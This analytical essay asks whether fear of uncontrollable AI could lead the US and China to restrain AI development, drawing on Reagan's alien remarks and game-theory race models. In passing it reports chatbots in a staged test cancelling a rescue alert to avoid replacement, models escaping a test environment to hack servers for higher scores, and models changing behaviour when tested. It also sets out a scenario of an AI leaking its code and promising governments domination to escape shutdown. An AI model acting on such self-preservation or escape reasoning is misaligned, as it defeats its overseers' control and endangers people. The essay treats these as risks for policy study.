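# Would a Shared AI Danger Push Rival States Toward Restraint?

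## What the common-enemy hypothesis claims

The common-enemy hypothesis is that rival states would hold back in developing artificial intelligence if they all saw uncontrolled AI as a danger to themselves. Discussion centers on the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. The idea is much older than AI. Richard Nixon and Mao Zedong put aside decades of hostility in 1972 because both feared the Soviet Union, and Ronald Reagan liked to remark that an invasion from space would make nations forget their differences. An AI that no human could stop would seem to give the United States and China a similar reason to cooperate.

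The common-enemy hypothesis requires each government to want to survive, but not to like its rivals. Much else has to be true before that wish leads a government to decide not to build a powerful system, and most people who make the argument don't claim nearly that much.

### Who has argued for it

In his September 2025 New York Times column, *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, Thomas Friedman predicted that AI would drive the two countries closer together. One reason he gave was commercial. Once AI is in every product, he argued, an American will not accept a Chinese hip implant that learns about his body unless the two countries have agreed on how such devices may behave. His other reason was the danger, both from people who misuse AI and from AI "going rogue itself." A person can use a robot to mow his own lawn or to tear up his neighbor's, and Friedman wrote that the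 robot may soon decide for itself which to do.

Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, proposed the remedy. He wants the two countries to build a "trust adjudicator" into every AI system. This software layer would check each action against national laws and, where no law applies, against widely shared moral principles. Countries that refused to join would lose access to the trusted zone. The plan involves very little restraint, because the adjudicator would limit what AI products do but leave their makers free to build ever more capable ones. Friedman granted in the same column that neither country would be eager to accept constraints that slow its AI industry.

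Friedman returned to the subject in The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), shortly before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. Anthropic and OpenAI had limited the release of new models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Friedman now worried mainly about small groups of criminals or terrorists who might get hold of them. Mundie argued that for years the American and Chinese governments could each respond to a blackout by causing one in return, but that this threat does not deter such groups. He wanted the two governments to lead in controlling who gets these systems and in building defenses. That is closer to non-proliferation than to restraint, since the two leading powers would keep the capability and deny it to others.

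The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss-based foundation, has carried two pieces on this theme. One of them, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), first appeared on the Forbes website, and GCSP notes that the views are not necessarily its own. It lists four dangers on which governments are converging: cyberattacks on critical systems, help for makers of biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict or control. The AI itself is the enemy only in the last, which is by the commentary's own account the most debated of the four. In the others, the enemy is a person or state using AI as a tool. The proposals are also modest, and a company could follow them all without limiting how fast it builds. Governments would give extra scrutiny to models trained with more than roughly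 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations, developers would test those models before release, and companies would report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre, argued in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible where formal regulation fails, as it did over the ozone layer and infectious disease. He wrote that a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring rivals "to the table." That may be true, but rivals can negotiate for years without making concessions.

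The strongest version of the hypothesis appears in *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial that the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard published before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026. It starts from the premise that no nation can survive an uncontrollable superintelligence, and concludes that the two leaders should impose strict containment on AI models that improve themselves. But even this editorial gives advice about what Trump and Xi should do, whereas the common-enemy hypothesis predicts what governments would do, so a person can accept the advice while doubting the prediction.

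### What kind of danger

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Friedman took an example from a Bloomberg article. Researchers working with Anthropic gave leading chatbots a scenario in which an executive planned to replace them with a successor whose goals differed from theirs. Later in the scenario, the executive lay unconscious in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels, and a rescue alert had gone out. The chatbots' instructions allowed them to cancel only false alarms. More than half cancelled the alert anyway and gave avoiding replacement as a reason.

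That was a staged test, and the researchers stayed in charge throughout. Loss of control goes further and means that humans can no longer correct or stop a system. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe it as the risk that AI becomes too autonomous and too capable for people to oversee reliably. The three are American policy specialists who had just made the case for "common cause" in Shanghai and Beijing.

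Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described it to The Washington Times (2025) as "smarter than all people at basically all things." The Trump administration, however, uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Washington announced with Beijing in 2026 can therefore deal with ordinary AI, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* shows.

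The hypothesis is most plausible when these conditions coincide. If a misaligned system is too capable for anyone to stop, the country that built it has no special protection from it. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that both countries have a stake in AI that does not act against its makers' intentions, whereas many other dangerous uses of AI have military or intelligence value. For example, a general may want a better cyberweapon but has no use for one that picks its own targets.

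Whether such a system counts as an enemy is a separate question. A common enemy is an agent that threatens both sides. The Jakarta Post's *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should align on AI* (2026) comes closest to treating AI as one. It argues that leaders will ask who gets the edge from AI as long as they think of it as a tool, but would find themselves on the same side if they thought of it as an actor. As evidence, it cites an incident in which experimental models escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' servers to improve their scores.

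A common problem is a danger with no agent behind it, such as a disease or a drought. Y. Tony Yang (2026) prefers to view AI risk this way in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. He points out that nuclear arsenals belong to a handful of states and sit in known places under a chain of command, while AI models spread through markets and across borders. Mundie also called AI a "common problem," although Friedman's headline refers to a foe.

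Whether AI danger is pictured as an enemy or a pathogen affects what one should expect. An enemy can rouse people to fight, and it can tempt one side to make a separate deal with it. A pathogen does neither, and it calls for surveillance and early warning more than for an alliance. Neither picture captures well the fact that the two rivals' own laboratories would produce the AI threat. The Soviet threat that Nixon and Mao faced came from outside, and an outside threat normally gives allies a reason to arm. In the AI case, the rivals would have to stop arming because that would be the source of the danger.

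Social psychologists have a third notion, the superordinate goal, which two groups both want and neither can reach alone. Muzafer Sherif made it famous with his 1954 summer-camp experiment at Robbers Cave. Such a goal needs no enemy. Keeping AI under human control might qualify, if neither country could do it alone. If one country could do it by building advanced AI first and policing everyone else, the goal would no longer be superordinate and racing would look sensible again.

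### Restraint, talk and joint research

Restraint means giving up or delaying an AI capability that a state could otherwise build. It is easy to confuse with two cheaper things.

One form of cooperation is communication. After their September 2026 summit, the US and China agreed to set up an incident channel for warning each other directly of serious AI accidents. The channel may prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. The other form is joint safety research. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, had recommended much the same in May, including exchanges on how to organize the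 "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. It also wanted clear limits on what each side shares.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has taken this argument further than most. News Sniffer's *'Godfather of AI' warns governments to collaborate before it's too late* records that he told a conference in Shanghai that no country wants AI to dominate humanity. He expected no cooperation on cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, but thought a network of institutions could work on how to make a highly intelligent AI "that doesn't want to get rid of people." This is a common-enemy argument for shared research, and if that research succeeded, it would remove one of the reasons for restraint.

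A government would confirm the hypothesis if it left a system untrained or unreleased, to its own disadvantage, because it feared what the system might do to everyone. A hotline or a shared testing manual does not confirm it. Neither does a government that delays a model to fix a security hole at home or because it has run short of chips, since it is not acting on a shared danger.

### The five premises

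Spelled out, the argument from shared danger to restraint has five premises.

1. **Both governments believe that the danger is real and near.** A danger thirty years off leaves time to win first and worry later. In 2024, when the two governments held talks on AI in Switzerland, the Chinese delegates dismissed American concern about runaway AI as academic, according to four attendees who spoke to the newspaper for Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Beliefs do shift. By June 2026 Xi was warning publicly of a "loss of control," as CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports.

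2. **Both locate the danger in AI itself, whoever builds it.** A government that fears only the rival's AI has a reason to race. Bessent, who speaks for Washington in the dialogue with China, has also tweeted that the real threat to AI safety is letting any nation but the United States set the global standard, as the newsletter Pekingnology notes. That puts the threat in a country.

3. **Both rank the danger above losing to the rival.** It is possible to believe sincerely in a catastrophe and still think defeat worse, or likelier. Trump's summary in September 2026, which CBS News quotes, was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

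4. **Each believes that the other sees things the same way.** Private fear on both sides is not enough if each takes the other's fear for a trick. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally regards any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap." Mundie often senses that the Chinese are far more worried about AI than many Americans in industry or government, but he is one participant in a dialogue among experts, and his impression reveals little about what either president believes of the other.

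5. **Each can check the other's restraint, and both can keep it up.** Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, explains why checking is harder than it was with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count missiles. Counting algorithms, or working out everything a given algorithm can do, is another matter, and the same model may serve both medicine and war. Keeping it up is difficult for a duller reason, which is that governments change. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the Biden-era dialogue and found little interest.

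If, for illustration, each of the five premises had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But they are not independent, because a frightening accident might make several of them more likely at once, although an accident in a Chinese laboratory could just as easily convince Washington that the problem is China.

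There is also a trade-off between the third premise and the fifth. The less reliably the two governments can check on each other, the more both must fear AI before they will agree to stop. If each could see that the other had stopped, and could restart at once if it had not, stopping would not mean losing. A government might then agree to stop even if it feared defeat more than AI.

### From people to governments

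Much of the evidence on common threats comes from psychology, where researchers expose individuals or small groups to a danger and observe how their attitudes change. The hypothesis is about governments, so applying these findings to it requires a large extrapolation.

Unlike a participant in an experiment, who feels the threat and responds to it himself, a president responds on behalf of others, on advice from agencies that disagree, and with domestic opponents ready to call any concession a surrender. In the American case, competing private companies, not the president, build the technology. Experimenters often measure warmth toward an outgroup, a group to which the participant does not belong, but an American could come to feel warmly toward Chinese people and still want his own country to get to superintelligence first. Members of two small groups can also usually see whether the others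 are doing their share, which Sullivan says the two governments would struggle to do.

The experiments are still useful, because leaders are people, small groups conduct the negotiations, and public opinion sets some limits on what a government can do. Experiments can show whether a shared threat changes whom people see as "us" and "them," which matters a good deal for the second premise. They tell us much less about the third premise and almost nothing about the fifth, where the best evidence is what governments have done when restraint required sacrifices and what became of past agreements between rivals.

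| Premise | Evidence that bears on it most directly |
|---|---|
| The danger is real and near | Official statements, accounts of closed talks; surveys, for publics only |
| The danger lies in AI itself | The words officials use about whose AI they fear; surveys; experiments on group boundaries |
| The danger outranks losing | Costly decisions to delay or give up a capability; game models of how much fear would suffice |
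| Each believes the other agrees | Negotiators' accounts; game models of mistrust; experiments on how groups read each other's motives |
| Restraint is checkable and lasting | Cold War cooperation and arms control; the fate of alliances after a threat faded; technical work on verification |

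## The alien invasion thought experiment and how far AI resembles it

Reagan put the common-enemy idea to Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, and Gorbachev agreed with it. Two years later their governments agreed to scrap an entire class of nuclear missiles. This sequence alone doesn't show that the idea contributed to the agreement, though people who hope that fear of AI will restrain Washington and Beijing may be especially inclined to connect the two.

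### What the two men said

Reagan gave his own account on December 4, 1985, to students at Fallston High School in Maryland. In the transcript from the Reagan Library (1985), he recalls telling Gorbachev in private how easy their task would be if the world faced a threat "from some other species, from another planet," because the two countries would forget their local differences. He told the students he didn't suppose anyone could wait for aliens, but he thought he and Gorbachev could bring about the same realization.

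According to the American minutes, Reagan made a version of the remark at dinner on November 19. The National Security Archive's *Dinner Hosted by the Gorbachevs* (1985) records him saying he had just been telling the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that news of hostile aliens approaching on Halley's Comet would unite all the world's peoples. The minutes of the leaders' first hour alone together that morning, the White House's *First Private Meeting* (1985), don't mention aliens, but they do record Gorbachev passing on a Soviet forecast of a major earthquake in California and Nevada within three years and offering American scientists the details. This was an easy form of cooperation, because Moscow gave up nothing by sharing the forecast.

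In 2009, Gorbachev recalled a different exchange, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to fight UFOs*. He said Reagan suddenly asked him by the fireside whether the Soviets would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States. Gorbachev answered, "No doubt about it," and Reagan promised the same in return. In this version the aliens attack one country and the other helps it, whereas in Reagan's own versions they threaten everyone at once.

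Gorbachev had also replied in public much earlier. In *Speech given by the General Secretary of the Central Committee*, Gorbachev (1987) told a Moscow peace forum that he would "not dispute this hypothesis," though worrying about an invasion might be premature. He thought the troubles already in "our common home" were more important, above all nuclear weapons. Reagan, speaking at the United Nations that September, also turned from aliens to a danger that the two leaders' own governments had created. In the Reagan Library (1987) text, he reflects on "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" under an alien threat, then asks whether an alien force is already among us, meaning war.

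Reagan had probably had the idea for decades. Now I Know's *Reagan and Gorbachev's Green Pact* quotes a *Foreign Policy* report in which Colin Powell, later Reagan's national security adviser, traces it to the 1951 film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*. In the film, aliens tell humans to stop settling their conflicts by war or see their planet destroyed. These aliens resemble AI more than Reagan's do, because the danger they pose depends on how humans behave. Powell used to mutter "Here come the little green men" whenever the subject came up. Aides tried and failed to cut the alien comparison from the UN speech, according to The Fiscal Times' *Ronald Reagan, 1987* (2013), and it confused many of the delegates. Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Nuclear Arms Analogy Loses Chicagoans in the Heavens* records Reagan still using it in Chicago in 1988, when someone asked him to name the most important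 need in international relations.

### Whether the remark did anything

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces was real restraint, since both sides gave up weapons they already had. But the dates give little support to the idea that Reagan's remarks about aliens led to it. He had proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981, four years before Geneva. He announced that the two sides had agreed on the treaty in principle in the same UN speech in which he mentioned aliens, so only the Geneva remark came early enough to have helped.

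The Geneva summit produced a joint statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought," along with agreement in principle on halving strategic arms and on an interim deal covering intermediate-range missiles (National Security Archive, 2005). The Archive concludes that the summit mattered mainly for what the two leaders learned from it. A friendly exchange by the fire may have been part of that learning, but it is hard to claim more for it.

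Other explanations, including money, account better for the timing. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* notes that Gorbachev and Shevardnadze wanted to lighten the burden of strategic weapons to reform the economy, and that Reagan overruled the hard-liners who opposed meeting them. A chapter in *The Reagan Presidency* reports that the real value of crude oil exports fell by more than 90 percent between 1980 and 1988. Gorbachev told the Moscow forum that domestic policy now determined his foreign policy "more than ever before."

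Another explanation is a change in the Soviet bargaining position. Moscow had made an arms deal depend on Reagan giving up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his planned shield against ballistic missiles. The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov opposed this condition at the same Moscow forum and set out his case in *Of Arms and Reforms*. Gorbachev soon offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles.

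The danger of nuclear war had existed for decades, so it can't by itself explain why the treaty came in 1987. But Gorbachev said repeatedly that such a war would spare neither socialists nor capitalists, and there is no good reason to think he was pretending. The shared danger probably made a treaty worth having, and one became possible because the Soviet Union had a new leader and an economy in trouble.

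Reagan and Gorbachev's agreement about aliens did not help settle their argument over SDI. Reagan told the Fallston students that he could no more negotiate it away than barter with their future. In the same speech in which he accepted the alien hypothesis, Gorbachev accused Washington of wrecking the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses. The Los Angeles Times put that accusation, not the aliens, in its headline, *U.S. Perils ABM Pact* (1987).

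The two men also had different theories of how rivals stop arming. Reagan said at Geneva that countries build up arms because they mistrust each other, so the mistrust had to end first. An alien invasion is one way to imagine it ending overnight. Gorbachev told the Moscow forum that it was wrong to demand trust before disarmament or joint projects, because trust grows out of solving common problems together. If he was right, the United States and China do not need a sudden change of attitude about AI before they start on small joint tasks. They would still have to get from those tasks to restraint, and the alien thought experiment does not show how.

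### Aliens and AI compared

AI most resembles an alien invasion in that it would hurt every state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence. The resemblance is weaker for smaller failures. If a rogue system wrecked only the American power grid, Beijing would have to decide whether to help a rival in trouble, as Gorbachev did in his fireside talk with Reagan. Gorbachev readily agreed to help, but nobody expected the attack he was asked about.

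Reagan's aliens also mean to attack, whereas a superintelligence might do as much damage without hostility, for instance by using up resources that people need. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with the builders of a hydroelectric project, who flood an anthill though they have nothing against ants. The lack of malice does not make the danger smaller, but it may well make rallying a country against it harder.

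Astronomers in Moscow and Washington could also each have seen the aliens coming by pointing a telescope at Halley's Comet, without relying on the other side's word. The evidence about a misaligned AI, by contrast, sits mostly in the records of the company that built it, and experts disagree about how to interpret such evidence. James Fearon, a political scientist, has asked how anyone can constructively define a superintelligence that by hypothesis nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That seems logically right, but it doesn't give governments evidence they can check for themselves. Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, forty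 percent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. That is enough to alarm a cautious government, but a skeptical one could still doubt the danger.

Neither state could blame the other for an alien invasion, but an AI is developed in a particular country, so a rival government can treat the danger as a fault of that country's systems. Restraint would also require each government to stop its own companies from building something they very much want to build.

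The comparison is weakest on incentives. People want to build AI because it is profitable, whereas nobody in Reagan's story gets rich from the invasion. Rendall and colleagues write that advanced AI could bring changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and some writers think that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the world. Any harm would come after years of growing benefits, and throughout those years a government could reasonably think that the next model will be as profitable as the last and no more dangerous. AI might even make restraint easier, since Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could help monitor arms control agreements, which alien invaders would not be expected to do.

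### An enemy that can recruit allies

In Reagan's scenario, the aliens never negotiate. If they had offered Moscow a weapon to use against Washington, mankind would have stayed united only if the Soviet leadership refused. Human invaders have won allies by offering help against a rival. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with the help of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and would very likely have failed without them.

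A misaligned AI could try the same thing. Lukas Gloor described how in a 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which Rendall and colleagues quote. The AI could leak its own code abroad with a manual for rebuilding it. It would do best to pick governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain" and promise them world domination in return for their help. A government that accepted would get a system that its rival had spent a fortune developing, while the AI would gain a protector with computers and an army, beyond the reach of the people who could have switched it off.

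A government could accept out of fear as easily as out of ambition. Suppose it thinks there is a nine in ten chance that the offer is a trap. If it is confident that everyone else will refuse, it should refuse too. But if it expects a rival to accept and can't prevent that, its own refusal no longer keeps the AI contained, because the AI needs only one capable government to accept. A trap would catch everyone anyway, and in the one case in ten where the offer was honest, the rival would win.

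A natural reply is that the offer would give the AI away. A government approached by its rival's AI would learn that the rival had lost control of it, which until then had been only a theory, and that the AI betrays the people it works for. The government could pass the message on to its rival, and the two would then have what Reagan imagined, a visible enemy that had declared itself to both. An AI clever enough to plot would presumably foresee this and keep quiet.

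The reply works well if the AI makes its offer openly and early, while its makers can still shut it down. Its attempt to recruit an ally could then do more for cooperation than years of diplomacy. But the AI need not reveal its identity. If a supposed defector handed over the files of a rival's best model, most governments would see an intelligence success. Their own tests might not correct the mistake. Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often recognize a test and sometimes change their behavior in response.

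Even a government that saw through the offer might not respond with restraint. It would have proof that its rival's AI was dangerous, and might take this as one more reason to rely on its own. If Beijing announced that an American model had offered to defect, Washington would probably call it propaganda. The offer might also come too late. Rendall and colleagues think the only chance to stop a determined AI would come before it became superintelligent. An AI that waited until after that would lose little by revealing itself.

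Some rulers might also accept knowing the risks, because they were losing a war or expected a coup. Gloor's wording suggests that these would not be the rulers of the United States or China, which both have a great deal to lose. His scenario therefore threatens an agreement between the two mainly through third countries. That gives the two great powers a common interest in policing everyone else, but policing has its own drawbacks. In *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Brit asks whether unaligned AI is the alien threat of Reagan's speech and worries that the great powers would unite by sacrificing weaker nations. The United States might, for example, stop objecting to what China does in Tibet. The abandoned nations would then have little to lose and a lot to gain, which would make them strong candidates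 for an AI seeking allies.

AI can also divide rival states without plotting to do so. A model that finds software flaws or designs weapons helps its owner against the other side every day it works as intended. The owner already wanted that help and paid for it, so no rogue AI had to offer it. If the model is misaligned but still follows instructions, neither government has a suspicious message to intercept or anything to hand over to the other. The two governments would have to agree to give up the help while the model was still providing it.

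## Game models of a race in which both sides could lose control

A government deciding whether to give up a useful but dangerous AI has to guess whether its rival will do the same. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices like this. The analyst lists each side's options, assigns a number to every outcome, and looks for an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. Several researchers have modeled a race to superintelligence this way. Some conclude that two frightened governments could stop and others that both would race, mostly because their models differ in a few assumptions.

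### How a shared danger changes the game

Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the payoff for the state that picks the row, and the second is for the state that picks the column. The first table leaves out catastrophe, and its numbers are only illustrative.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 10, 10 | 8.5, 10.5 |
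| Race | 10.5, 8.5 | 9.5, 9.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival shows restraint, a state gets 10.5 by racing and 10 by showing restraint. If its rival races, the state gets 9.5 by racing and 8.5 by showing restraint. Racing is better either way, so both states race and get 9.5 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had shown restraint.

Now suppose that any race might end in an AI that nobody can control, and that each state counts this risk as a loss of 8.5 points. Both states bear the loss no matter which of them raced, so both payoffs fall by 8.5 points in every cell except the one where neither races.

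| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a restrained rival, restraint now yields 10 and racing only 2, so fear has removed the temptation to cheat. But a state whose rival is racing bears the risk anyway, and it still does one point better by racing too. This makes the game an assurance game with two equilibria, one in which both states restrain themselves and one in which both race.

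The payoffs in the second table come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which describes the situation as a trust dilemma. The paper's table matches that description only if each cell lists the column player's payoff first. If the row player's payoff came first, as is usual, there would be no dilemma, because restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. The expected payoff is 10p for restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, for racing. Restraint is at least as good when 10p ≥ 1 + p, which means p ≥ 1/9. A state could therefore do best by restraining itself even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. If that payoff is 3, the condition becomes 3p ≥ 1 + p, and the rival must be at least 1/2 likely to restrain itself. If it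 is less than 2, racing is better for any p, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

Katzke and Futerman argue for the ordering of these numbers but did not measure the numbers themselves. They start from two assumptions made by people who want to race: that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about their own survival. If so, they argue, a rival that saw itself losing might attack the leader's data centers before the work was finished. An AI able to defeat every army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. The sudden leap in ability that such an advantage requires would leave little time to work out how to control the AI. Even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own government.

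The first two dangers threaten any ruler. The last is a weaker reason for restraint, because a leader may expect to be one of the few.

### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how costly a catastrophe must be before pausing serves a state's own interest. Their paper is a preprint that has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The mathematics is simple enough to check. The model has five ingredients:

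- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, uses the same unit. A cost of 2 means a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. It is 0 when the two states are level.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, governs how much a head start matters. When σ is small, even a slight lead almost settles the race.
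- The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A state that wins by racing therefore has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival gains speed, which the model expresses through the boost B = (1 − s)/σ. Let L be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The state should then pause against a pausing rival if

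C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

and it should pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

Take the case with full winner's advantage (W = 1) and uncertainty of 0.1, which makes B equal to 1.5. At parity, each state has an even chance if both pause, so L is 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's chance of losing is 12 percent and the laggard's is 88 percent. The formulas then give these values of C:

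| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, at parity | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Leader, gap of 0.2 | −0.38 | 1.35 |
| Laggard, gap of 0.2 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states at parity both race if the harm from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, an outcome called Preemption. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, the states are in an assurance game, called Trust. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does, an outcome called Safe Harmony.

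The trust needed falls steeply across the middle range of costs. At a cost of 3, restraint is the better choice if the rival is at least 48 percent likely to pause. At a cost of 8, the threshold is about 3 percent. A government that is frightened enough therefore doesn't have to be certain that its rival will pause.

The fourth outcome, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. With a gap of 0.2 and a cost of 3, the leader is above both of its thresholds and pauses, while the laggard is below both of its own and races. The two states fear the AI equally, but the laggard has less to lose from taking the risk. If it also paused, it would have a 12 percent chance of winning. Racing while the leader pauses raises that chance to 38 percent and, after subtracting the risk of catastrophe, raises the laggard's expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.15.

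A gap can also encourage restraint. Mutual restraint becomes the only equilibrium once the cost exceeds 3.56, compared with 8.86 at parity. Above 3.56, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard prefers to pause because the leader has, so restraint doesn't depend on trust. In the model, a clear American lead could therefore either provoke a Chinese sprint or make an agreement easier, depending on how bad Beijing thinks a catastrophe would be.

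The thresholds also depend on the other inputs. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the two thresholds at parity drop to 0.81 and 5.9. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, they drop to 0.76 and 2.2, because cutting corners is less likely to decide the race.

The 15 percent figure is harder to judge. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, but note that the median forecast of outright extinction is often nearer 5 percent. In their formula, lower risk also means less extra speed, so at 5 percent mutual restraint at parity becomes stable at a cost of 2.9. But a state might gain as much speed at 5 percent risk as the formula gives it at 15 percent, and the threshold would then rise to 6.8. The prospects for restraint therefore depend on how much speed a state gains by neglecting safety, which nobody has measured.

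When both states pause at parity in this model, each still has a 50 percent chance of winning the race and collecting the full prize. That also makes the pause sound more like two careful development programs than a moratorium. If pausing meant that nobody built a superintelligence, neither state would win or have to fear defeat.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as saying that governments convinced enough about AI to take its dangers seriously would also see what winning is worth. His argument applies to any model of this type. Since C is a ratio, doubling both the fear of catastrophe and the value of victory leaves it unchanged. Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, polls and safety summits as signs that fear of catastrophe is rising. They may well be right, but the model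 requires that fear to rise faster than the value placed on victory.

### Where the prisoner's dilemma comes from

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American policy research organization RAND, reached what looks like the opposite result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Their model covers AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to succeed receives A and the second receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a probability x, below one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both incur a shared cost c.

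Against a rival at the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance game if c is larger. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, accelerating is worth 2 points. A shared cost of 1 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, while a shared cost of 3 gets them out of it.

Abraham and colleagues' model is much closer to Roussel and colleagues' than the titles suggest. In both, a state stops cheating a restrained rival when the expected damage outweighs the expected gain. In Roussel and colleagues' case at parity, racing against a pausing rival adds 32 percentage points to the chance of winning a prize worth 1, so the expected gain is 0.32. At their threshold of 1.59, the expected loss from catastrophe, including the forfeited prize, is also 0.32. Abraham and colleagues don't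 claim to know whether the damage or the gain is larger.

The two models differ on how a state should respond to a rival that is already racing. In the RAND model, the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so accelerating is always the best reply to acceleration. Roussel and colleagues make the risk depend on how the winner behaved, so a state that pauses might still win and prevent the catastrophe. That possibility is the only reason a high enough cost can make a state pause alone in their model. If a real pause means giving up any chance of winning, that reason disappears. A state could still have a reason to pause if a second reckless project added to the danger, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change the strategies.

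The extended version of the model adds the money that countries earn before the breakthrough. In each round, the breakthrough fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns instead. In the example above, with a shared cost of 3 and p at 0.9, a country that must pick one pace for all rounds will abandon the baseline if accelerating earns it only 0.12 points more per round, even though the catastrophe would hurt it more than the first-mover advantage would help. If p is 0.5, the extra earnings would have to exceed 1 point. So when the dangerous system seems far off, commercial profit can undo restraint that fear alone would have sustained. Restraint has better prospects when countries can punish a defector in later rounds, but only if they notice the defection.

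*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) derives its prisoner's dilemma from rivalry itself. Each state's payoff is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how much it minds the rival's capability. The formula leaves out any catastrophe that would hit both states, so neither ever has a reason to want less capability for itself. The model reasonably describes two governments that think only about their relative position, but it can't show how they would behave if they also feared the technology.

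The same paper describes firms that keep the profits from deploying unchecked AI while the rest of the economy bears most of the risk. A firm may therefore gain from racing even when its government would be better off stopping.

### When defeat counts as no better than extinction

Some governments may treat a rival's victory in the race to superintelligence as no better than the end of humanity, much as people who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War ranked communist rule below nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman accept that view for the sake of argument, because a state that cares only about its own survival loses everything in either case. Such a state may still build a superintelligence if it thinks defeat is more likely than disaster. They contrast this state with the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere and thought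 it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

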